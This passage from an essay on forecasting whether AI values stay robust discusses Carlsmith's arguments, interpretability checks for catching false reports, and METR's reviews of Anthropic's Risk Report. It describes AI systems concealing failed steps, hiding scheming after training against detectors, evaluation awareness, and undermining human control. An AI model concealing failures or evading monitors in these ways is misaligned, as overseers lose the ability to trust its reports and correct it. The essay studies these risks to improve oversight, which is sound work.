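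Carlsmith's main reply is that strange motives don't have to be fatal. Small flaws in a system's long-term goals could be disastrous if it pursued those goals with enormous power, but a system that follows instructions and rejects dangerous options can have odd motives and still act safely. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would, yet they can be reliable enough to use, even on images unlike their training data. Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic, still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with such motives, and he agrees that strange motives are harder to predict. His reply is therefore a reason to think a system's values don't have to match ours as closely, but it doesn't make a projection any easier to justify.

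### Outcomes that nobody can grade

Some superhuman work can be graded. For example, a computer can check a formal proof, however hard it was to find. But no such check exists for most of what the coding assistant might report after a year's work, such as whether its design will be safe to maintain.

Developers could use other AI systems as judges. Carlsmith considers taking a slightly weaker system that people already trust and running many copies of it, giving it more time, or dividing the work into smaller pieces. He doubts this will work across a large gap in ability, and asks whether a giant team of average online workers could evaluate research in string theory. When judges can't assess the output, they have to rely on the process that produced it.

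The relevant internal evidence would show whether the assistant bases its report on its representation of the work or on what it expects the judge to conclude. Researchers can test this in advance on tasks that experts can grade but the assigned judge can't. They would change the assistant's representation of the judge's opinion, leave its representation of the work alone, and see whether the report changed. This test reproduces a judge who can't grade the work, but not a situation in which nobody knows the answer. The assistant may also behave differently if it suspects an expert is checking.

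### Further training

Carlsmith distinguishes new options from new capabilities. In his example, a very kind and honest person gets the chance to kill you and steal your money. He finds that person's behaviour harder to predict if they first take an intelligence-enhancing drug, because the drug could change their psychology in unexpected ways. He therefore recommends that developers increase a system's capabilities only while it has no dangerous options, and test it thoroughly before giving it any. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which Mowshowitz discusses, lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale.

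Researchers would repeat the probe comparisons and interventions on the new version to find out whether training has altered the mechanism. They can do this only after training has produced the new weights, but still before deployment. This makes a projection to the next version much easier to support than one to a distant successor.

Carlsmith argues that no single generation of AI has to go all the way from human-level to vastly superhuman ability, because each can help make the next one safe. But the risk of failure still accumulates. If each new generation keeps the intended mechanism with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance that it survives ten generations is only about 60%. Checks between generations would improve those odds, but if researchers missed a failure, they would then use the faulty system to help check its successor.

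### Checks that need no right answer

Counterfactual simulation partly solves the problem of outputs that nobody can grade. The method copies a causal variable into questions with known answers and doesn't need the right answer to the new question, so researchers could still use it to look for signs that a mechanism has lapsed.

Suppose the coding assistant finishes a project that no human can follow and reports that every step succeeded. Researchers take its internal variable for whether a step failed and copy the value from the project into a hundred simple tasks. If the assistant then reports failures in those tasks, its internal state conflicts with its report on the project. The researchers have then detected a possible lie without knowing whether any step in the project failed.

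A set of such checks could even estimate a point on the curve. Let a be the share of lapses that the check flags, b the share of sound reports that it wrongly flags, and g the share of all reports that it flags. The share of reports that are lapses is then

L = (g − b) / (a − b).

If tests on gradable tasks show that the check catches 90% of lapses and wrongly flags 5% of other reports, and it flags 22% of reports on superhuman projects, we would estimate that 20% of those reports are lapses. But this estimate assumes that both rates stay the same on superhuman projects, where nobody can measure them. If the check caught only 30% of lapses there and the true lapse rate was 20%, it would flag 10% of reports, and we would estimate a lapse rate of about 6%.

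The check also assumes that the variable keeps its meaning and location. If the assistant had begun to store failures somewhere else, the check could pass a false report. It would also pass a false report if the assistant had overlooked the failure, because it compares the report with what the assistant represents, not with the facts. The check would miss any failure that doesn't involve the variable, such as a harmful action that the assistant reports honestly.

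A system might also deliberately evade detection. Carlsmith distinguishes training a system on a detection method from using the method only to validate the result. Training on the method is much more likely to produce a system that hides its scheming, but repeated validation can have the same effect if developers keep changing their training until the warnings stop.

The check can't supply a forecast, but it could make some target situations less dangerous if developers ran it on each proposed action and blocked any that it flagged. If 20% of actions were lapses and the check detected 90% of them, 2% of all actions would be lapses that got through. That could be tolerable for software that people can repair, but not if one of those actions could be irreversible.

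### Whether anyone can predict a complex agent without running it

Some computations seem to have no shortcut, so the only way to learn the result is to carry out every step. Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. An AI agent's work on a year-long project seems likely to be irreducible in this way. The agent reads its own earlier notes and responds to people and programs that respond to it, so a small difference on the first day could lead to a different project by the end. If the agent is smarter than its evaluators, they can't work out its decisions by asking what they would do in its place. Carlsmith also allows that some of what networks compute may not be explainable in the way researchers want. Forecasting the agent's behavior would then require running it in the target situation, which nobody can do safely.

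This is a strong objection to predicting everything an agent will do, but extrapolating a value-robustness curve requires predicting much less. Even though a chess program that beats every human will make moves its programmers never expected, they can be certain it won't move a bishop like a rook if it always chooses from a list of legal moves. Alan Turing proved that no method can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, but programmers can prove whether many particular programs will. Researchers might predict that an agent will never conceal a failed step even if they can't predict what its steps will be.

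The reply works best for properties that a mechanism can preserve at every step, and each step must be extremely reliable. If a project has 100,000 steps and a lapse is equally likely at each, a 99% chance of finishing without one requires a failure rate of about one in ten million per step. Other values can't be judged from single steps. An assistant could gradually make a colleague dependent on it through a thousand messages, none of which is objectionable by itself. A neural network also has no list of legal moves, so researchers would have to show that training had produced something equally dependable. Christiano bets that network behaviour has explanations and that finding them is practical, which is in effect a bet that this objection fails.

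### Values that depend on the world

The other objection is that whether a system acts on its intended values depends on its situation as well as its internals. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the meaning of a word such as "water" depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, so two people in identical internal states could mean different things by it. Similarly, suppose the coding assistant faithfully carries out its employer's instructions. Thieves then steal its weights, run them on their own computers, and send it the same messages the employer would have sent. Its activations and actions are the same as they would have been with the employer, but it is now working for the thieves.

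The definition of the curve has the same feature, because the mark v(x, M(x)) depends on the situation x as well as on the action M(x). If two situations give the model identical inputs but differ in facts it can't observe, its internal state will be the same in both. But v may be 1 in one and 0 in the other, and even a complete study of the model's internals can't reveal the difference.

One reply is to split the prediction in two. Internal evidence can support a claim about what the system will try to do, given how it understands the situation. A separate study of the environment has to show how often that understanding will be wrong. Anthropic's report, as Mowshowitz presents it, defines misalignment in a way that suits this division, because honest mistakes don't count. It defines misalignment as a hidden property of a computation in a particular context that could influence the output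 and that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would object to.

A drawback of the division is that, as Mowshowitz reports Soares pointing out, a system can do harm without being misaligned in this sense, for example by carelessly setting up subordinate agents that then behave badly. Even a perfect explanation of the first system wouldn't cover those agents. To project outcomes as well as intentions, an evaluator therefore also needs evidence about the people and programs the system will deal with. In the target situations, that evidence may be as hard to get as evidence about the system itself. A mechanism that makes the system stop and ask when it is unsure of the facts would be a partial remedy, and researchers could test it in advance. It wouldn't help with the assistant in the hands of the thieves, since nothing would make that assistant unsure.

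### A finding of low risk that can't be projected

A favourable conclusion about current models can fail to support a projection to more capable ones. Anthropic's Risk Report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

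The review was fairly lightweight and used only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Examples that the public version left out made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

According to Mowshowitz, the report breaks risk down into the probability of misalignment, the expected harm if it occurs, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. In an invented example, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, a 0.1% chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe if it is, and safeguards with a 50% chance of failing, so the risk is 0.005%. If a successor has the same values and safeguards but a 20% chance of being capable enough, the risk is 1%, or 200 times higher.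 An evaluator could correctly call the first model's risk low while knowing almost nothing about its values.

Limited capability is a good reason to consider a present model safe, but it isn't evidence of value robustness, and that reason weakens as models become more capable. It may already have been weakening when METR wrote its reviews. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with much greater access to Anthropic's data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The ability to do research isn't the same as the ability to evade control, but a model that can do more of a laboratory's research is likely to have more opportunities to interfere with it.

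Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay he adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff. Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

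METR's earlier reviews also relied on evidence that wouldn't carry over to the target situations. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic in thinking that evaluation awareness might weaken the company's assessment of the model's alignment. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. Public use is good evidence about a model whose failures people can survive and correct, but it would come too late for a system facing its first dangerous input.
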